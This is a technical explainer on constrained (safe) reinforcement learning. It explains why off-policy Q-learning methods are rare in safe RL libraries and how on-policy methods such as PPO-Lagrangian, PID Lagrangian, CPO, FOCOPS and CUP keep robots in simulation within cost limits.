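# Why safe reinforcement learning has few off-policy Q-learning methods, and why it matters

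## Constrained reinforcement learning, on-policy and off-policy learning, and Q-learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect more reward. Safe RL also limits the harm this behaviour may do, often including harm during training. Off-policy methods, which store their experience and learn from it many times, need the least trial and error of any RL methods. Yet they are rare in safe RL, the field with the most reason to keep trial and error short. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, describe existing safe RL methods as predominantly on-policy, meaning that they learn only from fresh data. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, report the same of most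 studies.

### A robot among hazards

A standard test problem comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks that Ji, Zhang and colleagues later rebuilt and extended in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). A small robot has to drive to a goal, which moves somewhere else each time the robot reaches it. The floor also has hazards, which are flat circles that the robot can drive through. The version described in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) has eight. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei assign a cost of 1 to every time step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as standing in a hazard, and 0 to every other step. In the experiments of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an episode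 lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so the robot may be inside hazards for up to 25 steps per episode.

The state, s, is the robot's situation at one step, which it perceives through its sensors. The action, a, is what it does next; for the two-wheeled model, this is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. A policy, π, assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The reward, r, is positive when the robot moves towards the goal and negative when it moves away, with a bonus for arriving. The cost, c, is a signal separate from the reward.

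Most algorithms also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value. Discounting applies to cost as well, which changes the scale of the limit. A robot that spreads 25 units of cost evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of only about 2.5, so comparing a discounted estimate with an undiscounted limit of 25 in effect removes the constraint.

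The whole set-up is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and the problem it poses is:

maximise over π:  R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, and E is the average over many episodes, since both the policy and the environment may be random. Ray and colleagues evaluate agents with the undiscounted version, where γ = 1 and episodes have a fixed length. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one cost is enough to show all the difficulties that follow.

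Safety in this sense means a limit on expected cumulative cost, which is weaker than it may sound. A robot that avoids hazards in half of its episodes and spends 50 steps in them in the other half meets the limit of 25 exactly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this as one of seven common formulations and says it is popular because expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so the same mathematics handles both. Other researchers use "safety" to mean that the agent never enters an unsafe state, that a shield blocks dangerous actions before the agent can carry them out, or that a control barrier function, a condition from control theory, keeps the system inside an admissible region. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) surveys the barrier function approach.

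### Putting a price on cost

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward is the obvious way to discourage cost, but nobody knows the right penalty beforehand. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how hard it is to find by trial and error. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and, in the hardest version, almost never running out of energy. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement and trained a separate agent for each combination. Of the 49 agents trained with the first two requirements, 2 satisfied both and still did the task well, while none of the 343 trained with all three requirements succeeded. A finer grid might have included a good combination, but it would have required even more training runs.

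OpenAI illustrates the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. Instead of fixing the fine, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is that fine. It enters a combined objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0

We choose the policy to maximize L and λ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, C(π) − d is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without bound. If a policy stays within the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The policy that maximizes this smallest L is therefore the highest-reward policy within the limit, which is the solution to the original problem.

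Primal-dual methods look for this point by alternating two steps. With λ held still, they improve the policy; since λd is then a constant, this is ordinary RL with r − λc in place of the reward. With the policy held still, they adjust the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. Suppose the robot averages 40 hazard steps per episode against a limit of 25, leaving discounting aside, and η is 0.01. Then λ rises by 0.15, say from 0.10 to 0.25. A shortcut that spends five steps in a hazard and gains 0.8 in reward was worth taking at the old price, for a net gain of 0.3. At the new price it loses 0.45, and the next round of policy improvement should steer around the hazard. Once the average drops below 25, λ starts to fall and the shortcut becomes attractive again. Liu and colleagues suggest this as one cause of the swings around the limit that are common in primal-dual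 training.

The scheme is sound in theory. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) cites a proof that CMDPs have no duality gap, which means the best attainable value is the same whether the maximisation over policies or the minimisation over λ comes first. In practice, the second step requires C(π) for the current policy, which on-policy and off-policy methods obtain in quite different ways.

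### What becomes of a transition

Each step the robot takes produces one transition, consisting of the state s, the action a, the reward r, the cost c and the next state s′. On-policy and off-policy learning differ in what the algorithm does with that transition afterwards.

An on-policy method collects a batch of transitions with its current policy, perhaps from twenty episodes, uses them to improve the policy, and then discards them. Some methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), make several passes over the batch first, but they too must soon discard it because the policy has changed and the batch no longer reflects the robot's behaviour. Fresh data makes C(π) easy to estimate, because the algorithm only has to average the number of hazard steps per episode over the batch. The estimate is noisy, but it is measured directly from the current policy.

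An off-policy method stores the transition in a replay buffer, which often holds up to a million transitions. Each update draws a small random batch from the buffer, so a single transition can contribute to many updates, long after the policy that produced it has changed. The behaviour policy, which collects the data, can therefore differ from the target policy, which the algorithm learns. The behaviour policy is usually an earlier or more exploratory version of the target policy, but it could also be a human driver or a conventional controller.

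This reuse is the main reason off-policy methods are more sample-efficient, meaning that they need less interaction to reach a given performance. OpenAI's *Part 2*, a tutorial chapter on the kinds of RL algorithm, gives the same explanation for the efficiency of Q-learning methods, but notes that they are less stable in training.

However, the λ update needs the current policy's average cost per episode, which the buffer does not contain. Each stored c remains correct, because the cost of an action in a given state does not depend on which policy chose it. But averaging the episode totals over the buffer gives the cost of a mixture of past policies. An off-policy method therefore usually has to estimate the current policy's cost, while an on-policy method can calculate it from the episodes it has just collected. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement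 Learning* that even a small error in this estimate can move λ in the wrong direction, for example when the true cost is just under the limit and the estimate is just over it. They see this as the reason most primal-dual methods are on-policy and need so many samples.

### The Q-learning update

The estimate usually takes the form of a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected future total of reward, or of cost, after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns the Q-function for reward one transition at a time:

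Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The rule moves the current estimate, Q(s, a), a fraction α of the way towards the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The target is the reward just received, r, plus the discounted value of the best action a′ available in the next state, s′.

This target does not depend on how the action was chosen. Once the robot takes action a in state s, the environment alone determines r and s′, whether a came from the current policy, last week's policy or a coin toss. The target then uses the maximum Q-value over all actions in s′, so it doesn't use the action the robot actually took there. The behaviour policy affects only which state-action pairs appear in the data. With a table of Q-values, the method converges to the optimal values as long as every pair keeps receiving updates and the step sizes shrink suitably.

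Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually took in s′. In a well-known exercise that shows the difference, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and picks a random action one time in ten to explore. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, right along the edge. That route is best for an agent that never moves randomly, but during training random moves sometimes send the agent over the cliff. Sarsa's values include those falls, so it learns a longer route further from the edge and scores better while it is still exploring.

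In safe RL, training cost is the cost the agent incurs while collecting data, and test cost is the cost the learned policy incurs during evaluation. The edge route has a low test cost and a high training cost. Under an on-policy method, the two costs stay close because the policy being learned also collects the data.

### Two senses of "Q-learning"

In the strict sense, Q-learning has no separate policy. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state, apart from occasional random moves for exploration. The best-known modern form of this value-based Q-learning is the deep Q-network (DQN). It replaces the table with a neural network, trains on data from a replay buffer, and computes its targets with an older copy of the network so that they do not shift with every update. DQN suits problems with a short list of actions, because the network can output a value for each.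 Girstl and colleagues built a constrained version, SafeDQN, for an agent that moves up, down, left or right through a maze, and trained it on r − λc.

The two-wheeled robot has no such list because its actions form a continuum, and finding the best one would take a search at every update. Off-policy actor-critics avoid the search by training a second network, the actor, to output actions to which the Q-function, now called the critic, gives a high value. The target then no longer contains a maximum. In its simplest form it is r + γ Q(s′, a′), where the current actor supplies a′. The target still does not depend on the behaviour policy, so old transitions remain usable. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its refinement TD3, the actor outputs a single action. In soft actor-critic (SAC), it outputs a probability distribution, and the objective includes a bonus for keeping that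 distribution spread out. OpenAI's tutorial places DDPG between Q-learning and methods that optimise a policy directly. This is fair, because DDPG learns a policy, but the policy's only information about the future comes from a Q-function.

Adding a cost limit to SAC or TD3 means adding a cost critic, a learned Q-function for cost, beside the reward critic. The actor then learns to output actions for which the reward critic's value minus λ times the cost critic's value is high. Liu and colleagues describe how the standard versions, SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, update λ. These methods draw states from the replay buffer, use the current actor to select an action in each, average the cost critic's predictions and compare the average with the limit d. The predictions may be wrong, and the states come from older policies. Girstl and colleagues avoid this estimate by adjusting λ from the measured cost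 of the episode that just ended. This update requires no critic, but it counts the cost of exploratory moves.

Researchers use the name "Q-learning" for both families. Li and colleagues call their algorithm Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning, or COX-Q, but they built it on SAC, so it has an actor, and the "Q" refers to how it trains its critics. A reader who counts "Q-learning methods for safe RL" by title will mix algorithms with different weaknesses. Always taking the action with the best Q-value, as DQN does, can fail under a cost limit because the best permissible policy sometimes has to randomise between actions, which SAC's actor can do. Errors in a cost critic can distort the policy learned by any off-policy method that relies on that critic, with or without an actor.

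## How few off-policy methods there are, and how the field came to be on-policy

Most of the algorithms in the main safe RL software libraries learn on-policy. The best place to count them is OmniSafe, a library from Peking University that Girstl and colleagues used for their comparisons. In August 2026, its *Supported Algorithms* listed 35 algorithms.

### Counting the algorithms

Thirteen of the 35 algorithms are listed as on-policy. Six more are listed separately as methods that reformulate the decision problem, for example by cutting an episode short, but all six train with PPO or its on-policy predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). That makes 19 on-policy algorithms, compared with nine off-policy ones. Of the remaining seven, four are model-based, meaning that they plan with a learned model of the environment, and three are offline, meaning that they learn from a fixed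 dataset and never act during training.

Six of the nine off-policy entries combine one of three learners (DDPG, TD3 or SAC) with one of two rules for adjusting λ. One rule is the plain Lagrangian update. The other is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which sets λ from the current excess cost, its trend and the excess accumulated so far. The remaining three entries use control barrier functions. None of the nine is a value-based Q-learner like DQN.

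Such combinations also increase the on-policy count. Grouped by how they handle the constraint, the 19 on-policy entries reduce to about twelve ideas and the nine off-policy entries to three, so the ratio is about four to one in ideas, compared with about two to one in entries. Two of the three off-policy ideas, the Lagrangian and PID rules, also appear among the on-policy entries.

The gap used to be wider on either measure. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) includes an earlier version of the registry, with the same 19 on-policy algorithms but only three off-policy ones, the Lagrangian versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC. The developers have since added the PID versions and the barrier methods.

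All 16 algorithms in a second library, SafePO, are on-policy. Ji and colleagues released it with *Safety-Gymnasium* and describe all 16 as safe RL algorithms, but six have no constraint: policy gradient, natural policy gradient, PPO, TRPO and two multi-agent methods. Of the ten constrained algorithms, eight are for single agents and two are for teams.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead implemented five off-policy methods for simulated driving in their library *SafeRL-Kit*, all built on TD3. One method moves an unsafe action to the nearest action it predicts to be safe, another hands control to a separate recovery policy when the predicted risk is too high, and the other three build the constraint into the training objective. The researchers wanted to use driving logs and human demonstrations, which an on-policy method cannot learn from directly. They also complained that OpenAI's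 earlier code needed tens of millions of interactions because its algorithms were on-policy.

| Constrained algorithms in | On-policy | Off-policy | Model-based | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym baselines, 2019 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeRL-Kit, 2022 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| SafePO, 2023 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OmniSafe, 2023 | 19 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| OmniSafe, August 2026 | 19 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

Libraries show what a researcher can download and run, and this strongly affects which baselines appear in later papers. But many published methods are never added to a library.

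### How researchers explain the gap

Researchers who work on off-policy methods mostly attribute the gap to technical difficulty. According to Li and colleagues, on-policy methods dominate because the policy that collects the data is also the policy being learned, so each update can enforce the limit directly. Off-policy methods lack this link, which they say leads to cost critics that underestimate cost and exploration that ignores it. Wu and colleagues give a more specific version of the first problem, in which a small error in the cost estimate can push λ in the wrong direction. Kuznetsov writes in *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-policy* that most earlier work traded sample efficiency for stable results.

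These explanations are consistent with each other, and the mechanisms they describe are real. But they all come from people presenting or defending off-policy methods, who have some reason to stress both the gap and the technical problems behind it. They were also given after the fact, and the difficulties that make off-policy methods hard to get working today may not be why researchers first chose on-policy methods. The history suggests that habit was also a reason.

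### From wireless transmitters to Safety Gym

Constrained Q-learning is older than deep safe RL. Operations researchers were studying constrained decision problems by the early 1980s, and could solve small ones by linear programming if they knew the transition probabilities. Communications engineers could use the same mathematics to save a transmitter's power while keeping the average delay under a limit. In 2007 Dejan Djonin and Vikram Krishnamurthy adapted Q-learning to this problem for a wireless link, without giving the algorithm the channel and traffic statistics beforehand. Such problems can have few enough states and actions to store the Q-values in a table.

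When researchers began using deep learning to solve CMDPs on simulated robots, the leading method was on-policy from the start. Joshua Achiam and three colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a version of TRPO with a cost limit, in 2017. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam calls it the first constrained deep RL algorithm to guarantee that every update nearly satisfies the constraint. The 2017 experiments compared CPO with two other on-policy methods, TRPO and a primal-dual method.

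Safety Gym followed in November 2019, with Achiam as one of its three authors. Ray and colleagues ran five algorithms on its 18 constrained environments: PPO and TRPO without constraints, the Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. They based their PPO code on Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library, which also contained DDPG, TD3 and SAC, so a lack of off-policy code probably doesn't explain why the baselines included no off-policy method. They may simply have benchmarked the constrained algorithms that deep RL researchers already knew, which were on-policy.

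They were surprised that the plain Lagrangian methods kept to the limit much better than CPO. This could have been an opportunity to try off-policy learning, since a Lagrangian penalty works with any RL algorithm, whereas CPO's guarantee depends on TRPO's small, controlled updates. Achiam's group instead improved the Lagrangian method itself by adding a PID rule for λ, which they tested on PPO. Achiam says that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and inspired the rule.

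So the best-known algorithm, the standard benchmark and the main improvement to the Lagrangian baseline share an author and an on-policy foundation. We can only infer that this led other researchers to use on-policy methods, though the later libraries offer some support for it.

### How the baselines spread

OpenAI released the code for its experiments as Safety Starter Agents. It did not maintain the code, and the underlying software soon became obsolete, but Ji, Zhou and colleagues credit the code with helping later researchers. Ji and colleagues checked SafePO's implementations of CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian against OpenAI's versions. *Safety-Gymnasium* also kept Safety Gym's three robots and its goal, button and push tasks.

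This continuity makes on-policy research easier. Someone with a new variant of PPO can run it on familiar robots, compare it with baselines that others have already debugged, and report results in a form reviewers recognize, while someone developing a constrained DQN has much less to start from. When Girstl and colleagues wanted a value-based method to compare with SafeDSR, the algorithm they published in July 2026, they wrote SafeDQN themselves. Their maze had four discrete actions, so they also needed an experimental version of OmniSafe to run that library's algorithms. They cite this version as a proposed code change from November 2023.

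Missing code can't be the whole explanation. SafeRL-Kit offered five off-policy methods in 2022, and OmniSafe has included constrained versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC since 2023, but in 2026 Li and colleagues still described off-policy safe RL as less studied. *Off-Policy Algorithms*, part of OmniSafe's documentation, also gives direct evidence of a technical problem. In four navigation tasks with a lot of randomness, the library's off-policy methods needed more training to estimate their Q-functions accurately, so the developers extended the runs from one million steps to three million.

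Habit and difficulty may also reinforce each other. OmniSafe's registry includes all eight on-policy approaches that Li and colleagues name in their review of earlier work. It includes none of the three off-policy algorithms they name that go beyond the standard Lagrangian and PID versions: Worst-Case SAC (2021), Wu and colleagues' CAL (2024) and ORAC (2025). The first two correct for cost critics that underestimate cost, and ORAC explores more actively. A researcher who picks an off-policy baseline from OmniSafe will therefore probably get a version without these corrections, and may conclude that off-policy learning is unsafe in general. Li and colleagues cite the OmniSafe benchmark as evidence that off-policy approaches struggle with cost limits. But the only constrained off-policy methods in that benchmark are the Lagrangian and PID versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC, so it provides little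 evidence about the newer algorithms.

### The part played by continuous actions

Every robot in Safety Gym has continuous actions. To run DQN on one, a researcher would have to replace each continuous control with a few fixed settings. With five settings per control, the two-wheeled car has 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions, which DQN can easily handle. Doggo, the four-legged robot, has three controls in each leg, twelve in total, so it would have 5¹², or about 244 million, possible actions, too many for a network with one output per action. Girstl and colleagues call the alternative, searching the continuous actions directly, intractable in practice.

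This largely explains why the OmniSafe registry has no online value-based Q-learner. The library's algorithms were validated on Safety Gym and on tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit, and DQN suits neither. The registry might have looked different if the benchmark had been built around discrete choices, such as network routing or lane changes.

Continuous actions do not explain the shortage of off-policy actor-critics, though. DDPG, TD3 and SAC do not need to search for the action with the highest Q-value, and all three were in print by 2018, a year before Safety Gym. If continuous control had been the only obstacle, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier should have become as common a baseline as PPO with one. The explanation must be either the trouble with cost estimates and exploration or the head start of the on-policy baselines. The available evidence does not show how much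 each contributed, but the trouble with cost estimates is better documented.

### Where "scarce" needs qualifying

The basic off-policy method in safe RL is nearly as old as the Safety Gym benchmark. OmniSafe dates the Lagrangian versions of DDPG, TD3 and SAC to a 2019 preprint, which the 2023 registry identifies as the Safety Gym paper by Ray and colleagues. They list no off-policy method among the algorithms they evaluated, so the credit is presumably for the general Lagrangian approach. Zhang and colleagues instead trace the off-policy Lagrangian method to a 2020 paper by Sehoon Ha and colleagues, who taught a four-legged robot to walk in the real world. That setting probably favored an off-policy method, because every extra hour of data from a physical robot means wear, falls and somebody's time.

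Not all researchers accept that on-policy methods are the safer choice. Kuznetsov argues that an agent that needs fewer interactions has fewer chances to act unsafely, and tested six modern off-policy algorithms on 30 *Safety-Gymnasium* environments to make this case. Six algorithms are enough for a benchmark, so the shortage is relative. Off-policy actor-critics are a minority in safe RL but are among the standard choices in ordinary continuous control.

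The imbalance disappears only in offline safe RL, where every method has to be off-policy. A hospital that wants to learn a treatment policy from old patient records, for example, cannot let each draft of the policy collect fresh data, so it has to learn from decisions that other people made. Counting OmniSafe's three offline algorithms, two of which its registry labels "Q-Learning Based", would raise its off-policy total from nine to twelve. Offline algorithms still have to estimate how much harm their policies would cause, but they avoid part of the difficulty because they do not explore and so cause no new harm during training.

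## How on-policy methods keep to a cost limit

To keep a policy within a cost limit, an algorithm needs an accurate estimate of the policy's current cost and updates that don't push the cost far past the limit before the next measurement. On-policy methods estimate this cost from the episodes they have just collected, and they limit overshoot by changing the policy only a little at a time.

### Measuring cost from fresh episodes

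In the benchmark settings of OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, an algorithm collects 20 episodes of 1,000 steps between updates. The average cost of those episodes estimates C(π), here without discounting. The estimate is less accurate when the cost varies more between episodes, and it varies a lot in navigation tasks because the hazards move to new places each time. In *Saute RL* (2022), TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of about 17 per episode when driving a simulated car to goals, but roughly one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more.

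Suppose the robot's true average is 25 and the standard deviation between episodes is 20, which is plausible given these figures. The standard error of a 20-episode average is 20/√20, or about 4.5, so 95% of such averages fall between roughly 16 and 34. A policy whose true average is 30 would appear to meet the limit about one time in eight. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, and reducing it to 1 would take 400 episodes, or 400,000 steps.

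This measurement is rough, but its errors have no consistent direction. With a step size η of 0.01, an average that is 9 too high raises λ by 0.09 too much, but the next batch's error is about as likely to lower λ as to raise it, so the errors largely cancel over many updates. Learned cost critics can make errors that persist from batch to batch, which do far more damage because they keep moving λ in the wrong direction.

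### From the measurement to λ

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ directly from the measured mean episode cost. The OmniSafe implementation does this at the start of each update, before changing the policy. According to SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the SafePO library also adjusts λ once per batch, using the cost of the current episodes.

The policy update relies on advantages. The reward advantage A_r(s, a) is the extra future reward the agent can expect from taking action a in state s, compared with letting the policy choose. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the same comparison for cost. PPO-Lagrangian combines them at the current price:

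A(s, a) = [ A_r(s, a) − λ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 + λ)

The update then makes actions with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. PPO's clipping removes any gain in the objective from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the data was collected. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps a large λ from producing huge updates. At λ = 9, for example, reward has a weight of 0.1 and cost a weight of 0.9.

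PPO-Lagrangian trains a network to predict future cost and uses the predictions in A_c. But it combines them with the costs the agent incurred after each action, and it uses the result only to compare actions. If every prediction is too low by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change. Wu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between reward estimates, which remain useful as long as they rank actions correctly, and cost estimates, which an algorithm has to compare with a fixed threshold. PPO-Lagrangian compares measured costs with the threshold instead of predicted ones.

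Even when the measurement is good, λ can be wrong because it responds late. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the ordinary update is what control engineers call integral control, because λ is a running total of past violations. λ therefore keeps rising until the cost gets back to the limit of 25, by which time λ is too high, and this delay contributes to the swings around the limit. Stooke et al. saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoots in a majority of Safety Gym environments.

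Their PID rule calculates the price from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit and I is the running total of excesses, which cannot fall below zero. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The K values weight the three terms, and setting K_P = K_D = 0 gives the ordinary update.

Suppose the robot's average cost goes from 40 to 28 to 24 over three batches, with I starting at zero. The excesses over the limit of 25 are 15, 3 and −1, so the running total I is 15, 18 and 17. With K_I = 0.01, the ordinary rule sets λ to 0.15, 0.18 and 0.17, so λ stays near its peak even though the robot is now within the limit. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.01 gives 0.30, 0.21 and 0.16, so λ is highest when the violation is worst and falls as the robot improves. The derivative term raises λ even earlier, while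 the cost is still climbing towards the limit.

Stooke and colleagues damped most of the oscillations on a difficult task for the four-legged robot by adding the proportional term. A larger K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. But the benefit of PID control may depend on the task and the baseline. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning.

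### Constrained Policy Optimization, step by step

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) applies the cost limit in each policy update, so it does not have to wait for a penalty to build up. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, start from an ideal update that considers policies close to the current one and chooses the one with the most reward among those within the cost limit. Because the candidate policies have not been run yet, this update would have to judge them from another policy's data. This is off-policy evaluation, which they considered too hard to rely on. CPO, the best-known on-policy algorithm in safe RL, was therefore designed partly to avoid the problem that off-policy methods have to solve.

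**The surrogate.** CPO replaces the candidate's true cost with an approximation, or surrogate, that needs data only from the current policy, π_k. For a candidate π′, it is:

C(π′) ≈ C(π_k) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

The states s come from the episodes of π_k, while the actions a follow π′. Since the recorded actions also came from π_k, the algorithm weights each one by its probability under π′ divided by its probability under π_k. With γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the average cost advantage by 100. If the current discounted cost is 2.3 and the limit is 2.5, a candidate with an average cost advantage of 0.001 has an estimated cost of 2.4 and is acceptable. At 0.003, the estimate is 2.6, which is over the limit. CPO estimates the change in reward in the same way.

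**The trust region.** The surrogate would be exact if its states came from the candidate's own episodes. A robot that steers slightly differently will end up in different places, some of them perhaps closer to hazards, and the surrogate ignores this. The error is small when the two policies are similar, so CPO considers only candidates within a trust region around the current policy. It requires the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to be at most δ. The complete update is:

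maximise over π′:  E[ A_r(s, a) ]

subject to:  C(π_k) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d  and  average KL(π′, π_k) ≤ δ

**The bound.** Limiting the change in the policy also limits the change in the states it visits, which lets Achiam and colleagues prove how far over the limit the new policy can be:

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

In this formula, ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The claim that every CPO update nearly satisfies the constraint rests on this bound, but the bound can allow large violations. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, the discounted cost may exceed a limit of 2.5 by 14. If ε is 0.1, the permitted excess is 140, which is more than the discounted total of 100 for an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Reducing δ tightens the bound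 slowly, because δ must be cut to a quarter to halve the excess. The formula shows what makes an update risky, but at realistic settings it gives little assurance that any particular robot will stay near its limit.

**Solving for the update.** A policy network has thousands of parameters or more, so CPO simplifies the problem again. It approximates the reward and cost surrogates as linear near the current parameters, and the KL divergence as quadratic. The simplified problem has its own cost multiplier, which CPO calculates from scratch at every update. Because the approximation may be inaccurate, CPO then checks the proposed step against the surrogate constraint on the sampled data and shortens the step until it satisfies the constraint.

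Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no candidate in the trust region appears to satisfy the constraint. CPO then takes a recovery step, which reduces the estimated cost as much as possible, regardless of reward. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also included a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon to the agent's cost.

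"Constrained Policy Optimization" compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region. CPO stayed close to the limit in every task, while the primal-dual method usually met it by the end of training but not throughout. In one task, a four-legged robot trained with the primal-dual method stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than λ could adjust. CPO avoids this lag because it does not carry λ over from earlier updates. However, the Safety Gym experiments later showed that this advantage did not make CPO better than Lagrangian methods in general.

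### What FOCOPS and CUP simplify

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trace some of CPO's trouble to its approximations. Besides the sampling error, it has errors from the straight-line and quadratic simplifications and from an approximate matrix inversion. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids the last two. It first solves CPO's problem as if the policy could assign any probabilities at all, without the restrictions of a neural network. The solution has a simple form:

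π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp( [ A_r(s, a) − λ A_c(s, a) ] / τ )

The temperature τ controls how strongly the policy responds to advantages. The shortcut from the earlier example gains 0.8 in reward but adds five hazard steps. If these figures are treated as its advantages and τ = 1.5, its relative weight grows by 22% when λ is 0.10 and shrinks by 26% when λ is 0.25. FOCOPS then trains the policy network towards π* by ordinary gradient descent, leaving out states where the policy has already moved too far.

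Calculating the exact λ for each update is impractical in large problems, so FOCOPS adjusts it using the measured episode cost, much as PPO-Lagrangian does. The worst-case bound applies to π*, but the robot runs the network's approximation of π*.

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm, CUP, that handles reward and cost in separate steps. The first step improves the reward without regard to the cost limit, with a penalty for moving far from the current policy. The second searches for the policy closest to this result whose estimated cost is acceptable. Both steps use ordinary gradient descent, and the second uses a multiplier adjusted according to the measured cost. The paper also extends CPO's bound to generalised advantage estimation, which most implementations use to reduce noise in advantage estimates.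 The general bound includes the number of states, however, so it is of little use for a robot whose sensor readings vary continuously.

### Training cost and test cost

The 20 episodes used to train an on-policy robot also test its current policy, so its training cost and test cost are nearly the same. They differ slightly because of sampling noise, because the update after the measurement changes the policy, and because some researchers turn off the policy's randomness for the final evaluation.

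This lets researchers measure violations without running extra episodes. Stooke and colleagues could add up all the violations in a training run from the training data alone. Ray and colleagues recommend a similar measure, the average cost over all of training, because separate test episodes leave out the harm an agent does while learning. Wu and colleagues instead ran 100 test episodes at a time to find the true cost of the current policy in SAC-Lagrangian, an off-policy method. In a simulator, those episodes only take computing time, but on a physical robot they would mean 100 more episodes of possible collisions.

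The training cost can be high even when it is known. An agent that averages exactly 25 hazard steps per episode over ten million training steps spends 250,000 steps in hazards without exceeding its limit.

### Where on-policy methods still exceed the limit

CPO's bound assumes that the algorithm knows the advantages and the current cost exactly, but in practice it estimates both. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the bound to a stricter kind of constraint, but its method also relies on estimates in practice. Later trust-region methods still have this problem. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduces C-TRPO, which reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. An exact version that started from a safe policy would never violate the constraint, but it would need to know the new policy's cost before running it. The practical version estimates this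 cost from the current policy's data and keeps CPO's recovery step. Lagrangian methods don't guarantee that the policy will stay within the cost limit during training, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the policy may violate its constraints while λ is still adapting.

For their benchmark, OmniSafe's developers trained each algorithm for ten million steps with a cost limit of 25, on eight navigation tasks and six tasks with a speed limit.

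| Algorithm | How it uses the measured cost | How it limits each update | Navigation tasks over the limit | Speed tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts λ | Clipping | 5 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| PPO with PID | Sets λ from the excess, its total and its rise | Clipping | 6 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| CPO | Enters it in the constraint on each update | Trust region and step check | 8 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
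| FOCOPS | Adjusts λ | Leaves out states where the policy moved too far | 7 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| CUP | Adjusts λ for the second step | Penalty on distance, then projection | 7 of 8 | 0 of 6 |

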